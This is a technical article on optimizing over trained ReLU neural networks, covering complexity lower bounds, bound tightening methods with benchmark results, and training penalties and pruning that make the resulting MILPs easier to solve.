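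The 3-SAT reduction needs an input for every variable, so it doesn't show that networks with few inputs are hard to maximize. Here the number of inputs equals the number of colours, however large the graph is. A method that maximizes a network's output in time $f(d) \cdot \text{poly}(N)$ would find these vertices in time $f(k) \cdot \text{poly}(N)$, and no known method does that.

Multicolored Clique is hard for the class W[1], which contains FPT and which most researchers believe is larger. The hardness of maximization with few inputs therefore depends on the assumption FPT ≠ W[1]. With $K$ hidden layers, the problem is hard for W[$K$]. Each W[$K$] is contained in W[$K+1$], so hardness for deeper networks requires only the weaker assumption FPT ≠ W[$K$].

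Accepting an approximate answer doesn't avoid the hardness in the worst case. Froese and colleagues prove that approximating the maximum within any multiplicative factor is also NP-hard. In the network above, changing the output's bias makes the maximum either 1 or at most 0, and any such approximation would distinguish the two cases. This depends on the change of bias. Without it, six colours give a maximum of either 21 or at most 20, and a solver that stops at a 5% gap might not distinguish them.

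### After the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Froese and colleagues also concluded that listing regions is essentially the best possible method, because the exponent of $n$ must grow in proportion to $d$. This assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that there is a constant $c > 0$ such that solving 3-SAT with $n$ variables takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps.

In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as

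$$(n + m)^{O(1)} \cdot 2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of $n$. The strong form of the hypothesis, which concerned clauses of any fixed length, fell with it. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of a similar algorithm without human input. Both algorithms also count the solutions, and both come with computer-checked proofs.

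Fortnow points out that the failure of the hypothesis doesn't make the results derived from it false. They lose their support, and each needs a new assumption or a new proof:

| Claim about maximizing ReLU networks | What it assumes | Position since October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No polynomial-time method works for all networks | P ≠ NP | Unaffected; P versus NP is still open |
| No method has an exponent that is independent of the number of inputs | FPT ≠ W[1] | The assumption is still open |
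| The exponent must grow in proportion to the number of inputs | ETH | Open, without its former support |

The second claim lost some of its backing as well, because ETH implied FPT ≠ W[1]. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT $\neq$ W[1]* (Molter, 2026) explains that one version of ETH is equivalent to FPT ≠ M[1], where M[1] is a class inside W[1]. The new algorithms refute that version too, so M[1] equals FPT. W[1] could still be larger, and Molter uses FPT ≠ W[1] to recover many lower bounds that had relied on ETH.

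For ReLU networks, FPT ≠ W[1] rules out a running time with a fixed exponent, but not one whose exponent grows slowly with the number of inputs $d$, such as $\sqrt{d}$. Molter describes a hypothesis proposed by Stefan Szeider that would rule out slowly growing exponents too. It concerns a graph whose vertices form a grid with $k$ rows and $k$ columns, where one must pick a vertex from each row so that every two have an edge between them. Trying every choice takes about $2^{k \log k}$ steps, and the hypothesis is that no method is substantially faster. This implies that finding $k$ mutually connected vertices in a graph requires an exponent proportional to $k$. Since the network has one input per colour, its exponent would again have to grow in proportion to the number of inputs. The known ways of writing the grid problem as 3-SAT use too many variables for the new algorithms to refute this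 hypothesis.

Another replacement gives a lower bound in terms of the number of neurons. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, under which no algorithm solves 3-SAT in $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$ steps for any constant $\varepsilon > 0$. The new algorithms do not contradict it, because their exponent is smaller than $n$ only by a factor that grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of $n$. They prove that the hypothesis carries over through reductions that enlarge the problem only moderately, such as the single-layer reduction above, which produces $2n + m$ neurons. If the Satisfiability Hypothesis is true, no method can maximize every network with $s$ hidden neurons in $2^{O(s^{1-\varepsilon})} \cdot \text{poly}(N)$ steps. Trying all $2^s$ activation patterns would then be close to the best possible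 in the worst case.

### Does the new algorithm speed up solvers?

The new algorithm has no practical use for formulas of realistic size. At a million variables, the factor $\log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}$ is still about 0.97 with base-2 logarithms, ignoring the hidden constant. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates from the algorithm's parameters that even the faster of its two versions tries every assignment for any formula with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the standard method in practical SAT solvers.

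Applying the algorithm to a ReLU network would also require translating the network into 3-SAT clauses. Fortnow notes that the algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because the translation into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Translating a ReLU network would probably cause the same problem, since its weighted sums would have to become logical operations on the individual bits of the weights and inputs.

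## How much does tightening the bounds before solving help?

The hardness results concern the worst network of a given size, but a user can remove some of the difficulty of a particular network by tightening the constants $L$ and $U$ before the search starts. Tighter constants shrink the triangle that the LP relaxation allows for a neuron, and they can sometimes be used to prove that the neuron is stable.

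Some methods of computing bounds cost almost nothing, and others can take longer than the problem itself. To compare them, add a second-layer neuron to the example network:

$$h_3 = \max(0, y - 1.2), \qquad y = h_1 - h_2, \qquad -1 \le x \le 3$$

Since $y$ never exceeds 1, the new neuron's pre-activation never exceeds −0.2, so the neuron is always off. A solver can drop the neuron's 0-1 variable only if some bound proves this.

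### Interval bounds

Interval arithmetic, the cheapest method, needs only one formula for each bound. If the outputs of layer $k-1$ lie between $\hat{L}_i$ and $\hat{U}_i$, neuron $j$ in layer $k$ has the bounds

$$U_j = b_j + \sum_{i:\, w_{ji} > 0} w_{ji} \hat{U}_i + \sum_{i:\, w_{ji} < 0} w_{ji} \hat{L}_i$$

$$L_j = b_j + \sum_{i:\, w_{ji} > 0} w_{ji} \hat{L}_i + \sum_{i:\, w_{ji} < 0} w_{ji} \hat{U}_i$$

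If the input to neuron $j$'s ReLU lies between $L_j$ and $U_j$, its output lies between $\max(0, L_j)$ and $\max(0, U_j)$. These output bounds are used to compute the bounds for the next layer. Bounding every layer this way takes about as long as running the network twice. In the first hidden layer, the bounds are exact if the allowed inputs form a box, because each input can then vary independently of the others.

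In later layers, a neuron's inputs are no longer independent. In the example, $h_1$ ranges from 0 to 3 and $h_2$ from 0 to 4, so the new neuron gets an upper bound of 3 − 0 − 1.2 = 1.8 and a lower bound of 0 − 4 − 1.2 = −5.2. Reaching 1.8 would require $x = 3$ for the first neuron and $x \le 1$ for the second, so the new neuron can never reach this upper bound.

### Two linear programs per neuron

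Optimization-based bound tightening, or OBBT, accounts for such dependence by solving an optimization problem for each bound. In its cheaper form the problems are linear programs:

$$U_j^{(k)} = \max z_j^{(k)}, \qquad L_j^{(k)} = \min z_j^{(k)}$$

subject to the limits on $x$ and the relaxed big-M constraints of the earlier layers. The procedure starts with interval bounds and works forward, so each layer's programs use the tightened constants of the layers before it. A network with $n_k$ neurons in layer $k$ needs $2\sum_k n_k$ programs. Grimstad and Andersson also tighten the inputs and outputs, which makes 1,092 programs for the ten networks on their oil field. With the shallow networks, all of them together took 1.6 seconds.

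The relaxed maximum of $y$ in the example is 1.5, so the linear program lowers the new neuron's upper bound from 1.8 to 0.3. The bound is still positive, so the neuron keeps its 0-1 variable.

Verification tools often get similar bounds without a linear programming solver. Sosnin and Tsay (2024), in *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening*, compare several such methods. CROWN, one of the best known, passes linear functions through the network instead of numbers. For the example it would use the upper limit $h_1 \le 0.75(x+1)$ and a lower limit of the form $h_2 \ge \alpha(2x-2)$, which is valid for any slope $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. Together they give

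$$y \le 0.75(x + 1) - \alpha(2x - 2)$$

With $\alpha = 0$, the right side reaches 3 at $x = 3$, no better than the interval bound. With $\alpha = 0.375$, the $x$ terms cancel and the right side is 1.5 for every $x$, the same as the linear program's bound. CROWN chooses a slope by a simple rule, while its successor α-CROWN adjusts all the slopes by gradient descent and matches the linear programs' bounds if it runs to convergence.

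### Exact bounds, with a time limit

Keeping the 0-1 variables integer makes each subproblem a small MILP, and its optimum is the tightest possible bound. In the example, the true maximum of $y$ is 1, so the upper bound is −0.2.

| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound | Largest excess output in the relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −5.2 | 1.8 | 1.34 |
| Linear program | −2.2 | 0.3 | 0.26 |
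| Exact | −2.2 | −0.2 | none: always off |

The subproblems grow with depth, and those for the last layers can be nearly as hard as the original problem, so a time limit is useful. If the solver runs out of time on a subproblem, the best upper bound it has proved is still valid because it is never below the true maximum. The best solution found is not a safe bound, because a better one may exist and the encoding would then exclude it. In the example, the solver starts with the relaxed bound of 0.3, and one split on $a_1$ lowers it to −0.2. A solver could stop as soon as an upper bound falls below zero, because a neuron that is always off needs no constant.

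### Limits on the output

The bounds so far use only the limits on the inputs, but a planning problem often limits the network's output too, and those limits can restrict the neurons before it. Suppose the example network must give $y \ge 0.9$, which happens only for inputs between 0.9 and 1.1. Adding this requirement to the linear programs shrinks the range of $z_1$ from between −1 and 3 to between 0.2 and 1.48, which proves that the first neuron is always on. Solving the same two programs again without that neuron's switch narrows the range to between 0.9 and 1.1, which is exact.

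This works well because the example has only two neurons in its first layer. In a wide layer, the other neurons can usually make up for a change in any one of them. Grimstad and Andersson show that if $n$ neurons contribute equally to a weighted sum, a limit on the sum must remove more than a fraction $1 - 1/n$ of the sum's range (99% for 100 neurons) to tighten any one neuron's interval.

The test used ten random networks with three inputs and 50 hidden neurons, and narrowed the allowed output from [−1, 1] to exactly 0. The measure was the average distance between the bounds in each layer, summed over the layers. With the output fixed at 0, this total fell by 1.4% using linear programs, 1.3% using a version that kept the 0-1 variables of earlier layers but relaxed the later ones, and 24% using MILPs containing the whole network. The whole-network MILPs became slower to solve as the output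 limit tightened.

### Quadratic functions with one to six inputs

Grimstad and Andersson then measured how tightening affects total solution time, including the time spent on tightening itself. For each number of inputs from one to six, they drew ten random quadratic functions and fitted a network to each, with average errors of 2.0% to 3.7%. Each test problem minimized the output of one network while requiring the output of a second to equal a given number. There were five problems of each size. They used Gurobi 8.1 and allowed 600 seconds for tightening and solving together, with a limit of one second for each MILP subproblem. The table gives average total times in seconds, and the number of problems solved where it was less than five.

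| Inputs | Hidden neurons in both networks | Intervals | Linear programs | MILPs of earlier layers | MILPs of whole network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 60 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.42 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 120 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 4.0 | 36.9 |
| 4 | 140 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 8.9 | 84.8 |
| 5 | 220 | 204 (4 solved) | 140 (4 solved) | 109 | 320 |
| 6 | 320 | 433 (2 solved) | 301 (3 solved) | 274 | 542 (3 solved) |

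With up to three inputs, the solver finished so quickly using interval bounds that tightening them further was a waste of time. With six inputs, tightening the bounds with MILPs of the earlier layers took 196 seconds, and Gurobi then solved the resulting problem in 78 seconds. This was the only method that solved all five problems. MILPs of the whole network should give tighter bounds, but many hit their one-second limit, and on average their bounds were looser than those from the smaller MILPs.

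Most of the gain at this size came from smaller constants in the encoding. In the six-input networks, solving MILPs over the earlier layers cut the total distance between lower and upper bounds from 48.2 to 7.1, but raised the share of neurons known to be always off only from 3.4% to 4.2%.

### The oil field

On the oil field, Grimstad and Andersson allowed the solver an hour after the tightening. All times are in seconds.

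| Bounds | Shallow: tightening | Shallow: solving | Shallow: result | Deep: tightening | Deep: solving | Deep: result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.3 | 3,600 | gap 7.5% | 0.3 | 3,600 | no plan |
| Linear programs | 1.6 | 3,600 | gap 4.7% | 2.5 | 3,600 | no plan |
| MILPs of earlier layers, 60 s each | 18.6 | 2,383 | optimal | 220 | 3,600 | no plan |
| The same, plus relaxed later layers | 115 | 3,600 | gap 15.5% | 274 | 3,600 | no plan |
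| MILPs of whole network, 60 s each | 613 | 20 | optimal | 3,543 | 57 | optimal |
| MILPs of whole network, no limit | 613 | 20 | optimal | 10,161 | 5 | optimal |

The whole-network MILPs did so well here because the fixed pressure at the platform forces each riser network to output one particular value, which is the strongest possible limit on an output. In the deep riser networks, the total distance between bounds was 13.4 with intervals, 4.1 with linear programs, 2.4 with MILPs of the earlier layers and 0.66 with MILPs of the whole network. The whole-network MILPs also proved that 11% of the neurons were always off, while intervals found none.

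The fourth row shows how uneven the benefit can be. Its bounds for the risers were slightly tighter than those in the third row, but the solver finished with a gap of 15.5% instead of an optimal plan. Small changes to a MILP can greatly change the branch-and-bound search, and each row describes a single run.

### Linear programs on newer solvers

These experiments date from 2019, and solvers have improved since. In the study of 1,080 networks trained on three test functions, Plate and colleagues used Gurobi 11 and tightened the bounds with linear programs. This roughly halved the distance between the bounds and raised the share of stable neurons by 5.5 percentage points. On problems that Gurobi solved both with and without tightening, the geometric mean time fell by 43%. But the number solved within 300 seconds rose only from 911 to 912, probably because solving time grows so steeply with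 depth that a network that needs hours will still miss the limit if its time is halved.

Plate, Ganzer and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks*, found a similar pattern with Gurobi 12. For networks with five layers of 25 neurons fitted to the peaks function, spending 1.2 seconds on linear programs to tighten the bounds cut the average solving time from 146.5 to 49.3 seconds. They also fitted networks with 30 neurons per layer, five of each kind, to simulations of two chemical processes, the conversion of carbon dioxide to carbon monoxide and the gasification of biomass. For gasification with six layers, the total time including tightening fell from 2,301 to 612 seconds. With eight layers, Gurobi solved none of the five gasification problems in two hours, with or without tighter bounds. For the carbon dioxide process with eight layers, it solved one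 of the five without tighter bounds and two with them.

On easy networks, tightening the bounds with linear programs could take more time than it saved. A penalty on large weights during training made the eight-layer carbon dioxide networks solvable in 0.4 seconds, but tightening the bounds before solving raised the total to 2.4 seconds.

### Rescaling the weights

Plate and colleagues also tried to shrink the constants without solving a program for every neuron. For any positive $c$, a ReLU satisfies $\max(0, cz) = c\max(0, z)$. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by $c$, and dividing its outgoing weights by $c$, therefore leaves the network's output unchanged. With a factor $c_i^{(k)}$ for each hidden neuron, and factors of 1 for the inputs and the output, the new weights are

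$$\tilde{W}_{ij}^{(k)} = W_{ij}^{(k)} \, \frac{c_i^{(k)}}{c_j^{(k-1)}}, \qquad \tilde{b}_i^{(k)} = c_i^{(k)} \, b_i^{(k)}$$

They chose the factors that minimize the sum of the absolute weights and biases. Writing each factor as an exponential makes this a convex problem.

On the 360 networks with ordinary ReLUs, rescaling alone cut the average distance between bounds to 39% of its original value, but cut solving time only to 94%. Rescaling followed by linear programs cut the distance to 16% and the time to 46.7%. The number of problems solved fell from 303 to 299, and Plate and colleagues caution that a few unusually fast runs may account for much of the average speedup.

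Rescaling probably doesn't explain why the figure of 0.467 looks better than the 0.57 for linear programs alone. Multiplying a neuron by $c$ also multiplies its bounds by $c$, so its triangle keeps the same shape in different units. Every solution of the old relaxation corresponds to one of the new relaxation with the same output and the same values of the 0-1 variables. The relaxation is therefore no tighter, and no neuron becomes stable. Rescaling can only change rounding and the path the solver takes. The two averages also cover different networks, since the 0.57 includes 720 networks with clipped ReLUs, whose bounds improve less with linear programs.

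### How tight the bounds should be

*Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks* (Badilla, Goycoolea and colleagues, 2023) compared bounds from linear programs with exact bounds from MILPs on 96 networks trained to classify handwritten digits. The two were usually close. In the worst case, which occurred in networks with ten layers of 100 neurons, the linear programs gave a bound twice as large as the MILPs, and the difference grew exponentially from layer to layer.

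Badilla and colleagues then used the bounds to verify classifiers with a one-hour limit, adding a third set that was even cruder than intervals and used one number for a whole layer. MILP bounds led to the most problems solved to optimality. Linear-program bounds did better overall when counting problems solved to within 1% of optimality, and the paper recommends them as a rule of thumb. Even the crude bounds worked well on the shallower networks, while MILP bounds worked best on the deepest ones. The paper suggests using crude bounds in the first layers, linear programs in the middle and MILPs in the deepest layers, but does not test this combination.

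Depth matters even more when a problem contains several copies of a network in a row. Sosnin and Tsay studied networks that imitate a controller and asked how far the controlled system can move in a given direction after four time steps. Each step applies the network to the state the previous step produced, which makes the problem very deep. They trained 100 networks with six layers of ten neurons and set a one-hour limit for each in Gurobi 10. The solving times below are averages over the problems Gurobi solved with every kind of bound.

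| Bounds | Relaxation gap | Tightening (s) | Solving (s) | Solved of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2,217,424% | 0.03 | 996 | 76 |
| α-CROWN | 8,302% | 65 | 572 | 82 |
| Linear programs, big-M | 5,016% | 9.4 | 423 | 86 |
| Linear programs, partitioned into 4 groups | 3,134% | 85 | 272 | 96 |
| MILPs | 40% | 1,126 | 5.7 | 100 |

A good controller brings the system back towards its target, so the true range of states shrinks at every step. The MILP bounds shrank too, but all the others grew exponentially. Sosnin and Tsay also tried MILPs that each cover a single layer, which takes time proportional to the depth. These MILPs took only 1.7 seconds, but the solver finished no more problems with the resulting bounds than with interval bounds.

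The benefit was much smaller in another of their problems, finding the largest difference between the network and the controller it imitates. Computing exact bounds took only 5.5 seconds and cut the average solving time from 1,238 to 885 seconds. The program also has to encode the original controller, and bounds on the network's neurons don't help with that part.

### When tightening pays

If tightening takes $T$ extra seconds and reduces each solve from $t_0$ to $t_1$ seconds, it saves time overall after more than $T/(t_0 - t_1)$ solves. Sosnin and Tsay's MILP bounds took 1,126 seconds, about 1,117 more than the linear programs, and saved about 417 seconds per direction. They therefore save time overall from the third direction on, and enclosing a region of four-dimensional space takes at least five directions. For their networks with a single layer of 60 neurons, the MILP bounds took 431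 seconds and saved about 55 seconds per solve compared with intervals, so they would save time overall after eight solves.

On the oil field, removing the 60-second limit on the subproblems for the deep networks added 6,618 seconds of tightening and saved 52 seconds per solve. The savings would make up for the extra tightening time after about 127 solves, a realistic number for an operator who updates the plan every day.

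This assumes that the bounds stay valid from one solve to the next. They do if the user changes the objective, adds constraints or narrows the input limits, because the neurons can then only take values they could take before. Recomputing the bounds after narrowing the input limits can also tighten them. The old bounds may no longer be valid if the user widens the input limits, retrains the network or loosens an output limit that was used to compute them.

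With $y \ge 0.9$ in the example, the second neuron's pre-activation, $2x - 2$, lies between −0.2 and 0.2. If the user later relaxes the requirement to $y \ge 0.5$ but keeps those constants, the program still excludes every input below 0.9 and above 1.1, although all inputs from 0.5 to 1.5 now qualify. The solver would report an optimum over the smaller range without warning. In the oil field problem, the whole-network bounds also depend on the pressure at the platform, so the user has to recompute them if that pressure changes. Bounds from MILPs of the earlier layers don't use the output, so they would remain valid.

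## Can a network be trained or pruned so that its program is easy to solve?

Tightening the bounds leaves the network itself as it is. Anyone who trains a network specifically for optimization has more freedom, because many sets of weights fit the same data about equally well, and some give far easier programs than others. One way to reach the easy ones is to add a penalty $R$ to the training error:

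$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(F(x_i) - y_i\right)^2 + \lambda R$$

The strength $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy training may give up to make $R$ smaller. Another way to make the program easier to solve is pruning, which removes weights or whole neurons from a trained network.

### Penalizing large weights

The L1 penalty adds up the absolute values of all weights and biases:

$$R_{L1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K+1} \Big( \sum_{i,j} \big|W_{ij}^{(k)}\big| + \sum_i \big|b_i^{(k)}\big| \Big)$$

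Under interval arithmetic, the gap between a neuron's bounds is $\sum_i |w_i| r_i$, where $r_i$ is the width of input $i$'s interval. Smaller weights therefore give smaller constants in the encoding, and the reduction compounds from layer to layer. The gradient of the L1 penalty has the same magnitude however small a weight is, so many weights end up at or near zero. The gradient of the L2 penalty, which sums squares, shrinks with the weight, so L2 rarely reduces a weight to zero.

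Plate and colleagues trained networks for three test functions with five strengths of the L1 penalty. The table compares each strength with the same networks trained without a penalty. The last column covers only networks whose programs Gurobi solved within 300 seconds both with and without the penalty.

| $\lambda$ | Solved of 360 (151 without penalty) | Distance between bounds | Rise in share of stable neurons | Linear regions | Solving time |
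|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-7}$ | 287 | 0.261 | 21.3 points | 0.996 | 0.280 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 326 | 0.133 | 14.6 points | 1.089 | 0.208 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 352 | 0.052 | 12.2 points | 0.817 | 0.109 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 358 | 0.024 | 21.6 points | 0.463 | 0.059 |
| $10^{-3}$ | 349 | 0.009 | 37.9 points | 0.283 | 0.028 |

With $\lambda = 10^{-4}$, Gurobi solved all but two of the networks and was about 17 times as fast. The two weakest penalties hardly changed the number of linear regions, so most of their speedup must come from tighter bounds and extra stable neurons. Weak penalties reduced accuracy only slightly, and moderate ones sometimes lowered the error on new data. Strong penalties raised that error, especially for Ackley's function, which has the most ripples. Plate and colleagues also credit regularization with making a previously intractable chemical-plant design problem solvable.

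Dropout had the opposite effect. It switches off a random share of the neurons at each training step, so the network has to store the same information in several places. On the peaks function, networks trained with 10% dropout had 4.1 times as many linear regions and bounds 12.8 times as far apart, and the share of stable neurons fell by 20 points. Gurobi solved 146 of 240 programs, against 217 without dropout, and took 5.8 times as long on those it solved in both cases. With 20% dropout, the networks had 3.5 times as many regions and Gurobi took 4.8 times as long. Dropout is a common default against overfitting, so a network trained only for prediction may be harder to optimize over for this reason.

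Clipped ReLUs stop the constants from growing with depth, but each needs a second 0-1 variable. Clipping at 2 cut the distance between bounds to 41.5% of its former value but the solving time only to 93%.

### Penalizing the bounds directly

The L1 penalty charges the same price for every weight, although a weight in the first layer widens the bounds of every later layer and a weight in the last hidden layer widens only one neuron's. Tsay therefore penalizes the bounds themselves. With $n$ hidden neurons in total, the bound-width penalty is their average width:

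$$R_{BW} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_j \left(U_j^{(k)} - L_j^{(k)}\right)$$

Computing the bounds adds little work to training, because each step only has to pass the input ranges through the network once more. The formulas contain only sums, products and maxima, so training software can differentiate them as it does the network itself.

Narrow bounds don't guarantee a stable neuron. A neuron with bounds −0.1 and 0.1 adds almost nothing to the penalty but needs a 0-1 variable, while one with bounds 5 and 100 adds a lot and needs none. Tsay's stability penalty measures how far each neuron is from being stable:

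$$R_{SN} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_j \min\!\left(\max(0, -L_j^{(k)}),\; \max(0, U_j^{(k)})\right)$$

A stable neuron adds nothing to the penalty. A neuron with bounds −1 and 3 adds 1, and training raises its lower bound because that bound is closer to zero than the upper one.

An older stability penalty, which Xiao and colleagues proposed in 2019 to speed up verification, averages $-\tanh(1 + UL)$ over the neurons. The product $UL$ is negative exactly when a neuron is unstable, so the penalty is high for unstable neurons. However, tanh flattens out quickly. Its slope is already about 0.0000002 for bounds of −5.2 and 1.8, so the penalty has almost no effect on them during gradient descent. The penalty did little in Tsay's tests, where bounds were wide, and Tsay also suggests that a weak gradient was the reason. Bounds start out much narrower in verification because the inputs vary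 only slightly around one image.

### Penalizing the relaxation gap

Tsay's third penalty targets the weakness of the LP relaxation itself. At a fixed input $x_i$, the network has one output, $F(x_i)$, but the relaxation allows a range of outputs. If the user wants to minimize the network, the relevant error is the distance down to the lowest relaxed output $V(x_i)$:

$$\delta(x_i) = F(x_i) - V(x_i) \ge 0$$

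The penalty averages $\delta$ over a sample of training points, and even one point per training step was enough. Finding $V(x_i)$ means solving a linear program, so training requires computing how its optimum changes with the weights.

The solver supplies this information along with the solution. Each constraint has a dual variable, or shadow price, which is the rate at which the optimum changes when the constant on the constraint's right-hand side changes. The equation for neuron $j$ in layer $k$ can be written as $z_j - \sum_i W_{ji} h_i = b_j$, where the $h_i$ are the outputs of the previous layer. Its constant is the bias, so with dual variable $\nu_j$,

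$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial b_j} = \nu_j, \qquad \frac{\partial V}{\partial W_{ji}} = \nu_j h_i^*$$

where $h_i^*$ is the value of $h_i$ in the relaxed solution. The second formula follows from the first, because raising $W_{ji}$ by a small $\varepsilon$ adds $\varepsilon h_i^*$ to the pre-activation, just as raising the bias by that amount would. Both formulas hold $L$ and $U$ fixed, although they also depend on the weights.

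That simplification can push training in the wrong direction. Suppose the first neuron of the example network has weight $w$, so that $y = \max(0, wx) - \max(0, 2x - 2)$, and we maximize $y$ with $w = 1$ and the input fixed at $x = 1$. The true output is $w$. With the constants fixed at −1 and 3, the relaxed output is $3(w+1)/4$, so increasing $w$ seems to shrink the gap between the two by 0.25 per unit. But the true constants are $-w$ and $3w$, which make the relaxed output $1.5w$ and the gap $0.5w$, so increasing $w$ widens the gap. Adding the bound-width penalty corrects this if it is strong enough, because the distance between the neuron's bounds, $4w$, grows with $w$. Tsay shows that the two penalties together approximate the full derivative, using one weight for all the bounds instead of the exact dual values.

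### Speed, accuracy and training time

The table gives results for networks with five layers of 25 neurons. The first three result columns are for Himmelblau's function. The last two are averages over all three test functions, relative to training without a penalty. The error is the mean squared error on new data.

| Penalty | $\lambda$ | Unstable neurons | Relaxation gap | Solving time (s) | Test error | Training time |
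|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 125 | 350.81 | over 1,800 | 1 | 1 |
| L1 | $10^{-4}$ | 105 | 0.28 | 2.02 | 32.9 | 1.7 |
| L2 | $10^{-4}$ | 70.5 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 12.1 | 1.9 |
| Bound width | $10^{-3}$ | 51.2 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 1.75 | 1.7 |
| Stability | $10^{-3}$ | 53.7 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 1.34 | 1.9 |
| Xiao's stability | $10^{-3}$ | 123 | 347.01 | over 1,800 | 1.00 | 1.8 |
| Relaxation gap | $10^{-4}$ | 125 | 0.01 | 582 | 0.90 | 10.9 |
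| Bound width and gap | $10^{-4}$ | 77.2 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 10.3 |

With the gap penalty alone, all 125 neurons remained unstable and the solve was slow. Adding the bound-width penalty let Gurobi solve the program in under a second, and the average test error was slightly below the baseline.

The strengths are not comparable between penalties, because L1 and L2 add up all the weights while the others take averages. At these settings, L1 and L2 reduce accuracy far more than the others do. On Himmelblau's function, Tsay found that the final objective value was at least 5% worse than with the unpenalized network at every strength of L1 and L2 except the weakest L2. When the L1 penalty was raised to $10^{-2}$, the solver ran out of time again on the five-layer networks, and the average test error was about 1,500 times the baseline.

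Harder functions needed the combined penalty. On the two-input Ackley function, programs for five-layer networks took 470 seconds to solve with a bound-width penalty of $10^{-4}$ and 2.5 seconds with the combined penalty. On the five-input version, with five layers of 50 neurons, the combined penalty cut the solve time from over 1,800 seconds to 0.52 seconds, compared with 1,042 seconds for L1.

Training the five-layer networks took about 108 seconds without a penalty. The bound-width penalty at $10^{-3}$ added a little over a minute, and the combined penalty added about 1,000 seconds. Even the combined penalty saves time overall in a single solve if the unpenalized network takes more than half an hour to solve, but not if it takes four seconds, as the two-layer networks did.

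Tsay's larger test was a planning problem that chooses which of 50 facilities to open before customer demand is known. A network predicted 50 quantiles of the later cost of serving the customers, and the program combined these quantiles with the cost of opening the facilities. For five hidden layers, the results were:

| Penalty | $\lambda$ | Prediction loss | Unstable neurons | Solving time (s) |
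|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.06 | 125 | 702 |
| L1 | $10^{-4}$ | 2.87 | 103.7 | 0.61 |
| L1 | $10^{-2}$ | 34.60 | 20.0 | 1.39 |
| Bound width | $10^{-2}$ | 2.86 | 18.9 | 0.19 |
| Relaxation gap | $10^{-4}$ | 3.07 | 125 | 104 |
| Bound width and gap | $10^{-3}$ | 2.91 | 48.4 | 0.39 |
| Bound width and gap | $10^{-2}$ | 23.18 | 22.9 | 0.06 |

The fastest program in the table comes from a useless network that the penalty has flattened into a nearly constant function. Solving times are comparable only between networks that fit about equally well, and among those the bound-width penalty and the weak L1 penalty both did well here. The bound-width strength that worked best here, $10^{-2}$, had raised the test error elevenfold on the five-layer test functions, so the right strength depends on the problem. To find it, the user has to train several networks and compare their errors before comparing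 solving times.

### Pruning a network and retraining it

Weight pruning sets the weights with the smallest absolute values to zero. Node pruning removes the neurons whose incoming weights have the smallest total. For a network with two inputs, two layers of five neurons and one output, removing 20% of the 40 weights leaves 32 weights and all ten neurons. Removing 20% of the neurons leaves 28 weights and eight neurons, which lowers the maximum number of 0-1 variables by two.

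Weight pruning also removes neurons, but only as a side effect. A neuron that has lost all its incoming weights outputs the constant $\max(0, b)$, which can be absorbed into the biases of the next layer, so the neuron can be removed. This happens more often in narrow layers. Lastrucci, Schulte and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning for Efficient Deterministic Global Optimization over Trained ReLU Neural Networks*, found that pruning 80% of the weights from networks of about 200,000 parameters removed 32% of the integer variables in deep, narrow networks but only 13% in shallow, wide ones.

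Pruning also tends to tighten the bounds. Deleting a weight drops a nonnegative term from $\sum_i |w_i| r_i$, and Lastrucci and colleagues offer a proof that deleting weights, with the others unchanged, never widens any interval bounds. The proof has a gap. The result holds if the range of every signal that loses a weight includes zero, as the output range of an unstable neuron always does, but it can fail otherwise. For example, suppose a neuron's pre-activation is $h_2 - h_1$, where $h_1$ lies between 5 and 6 and $h_2$ between 0 and 4. The neuron's output is always 0, but deleting the weight on $h_1$ lets it range from 0 to 4, which can widen the bounds in the next layer. Retraining can also widen the bounds again, but in the paper's experiments the average width fell steadily with pruning for every network shape and size.

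Their main experiment fitted networks of about 10,000 to 200,000 parameters to the peaks function and gave Gurobi two hours to minimize each. They pruned in rounds, each time training the network to convergence and then removing a quarter of the remaining weights, so removing 80% of the weights took about six rounds and 99% about sixteen. They then fine-tuned the network by training the surviving weights further. They also tested node pruning with structured perspective regularization (SPR), a training penalty that acts on all of a neuron's incoming weights together and so drives whole neurons towards zero.

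Gurobi solved all the unpruned 10,000-parameter networks within the limit, and pruning made solving them ten to a thousand times as fast. Most larger networks could be solved only after pruning. At 200,000 parameters, removing 60% of the neurons was enough with SPR, while plain node pruning had to remove 80% of them and weight pruning 99% of the weights. In the largest deep networks, SPR reduced the average gap between bounds by up to ten orders of magnitude.

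The unpruned networks had average errors of 0.9% to 1.9% at 10,000 parameters and 0.3% to 0.4% at 200,000. Pruning raised the error more in small networks than in large ones, and most in deep, narrow networks, where a few deletions can cut every path from input to output. Removing 99% of the weights from a small deep network raised its error by up to 70 percentage points. Mild weight pruning slightly improved the smallest networks.

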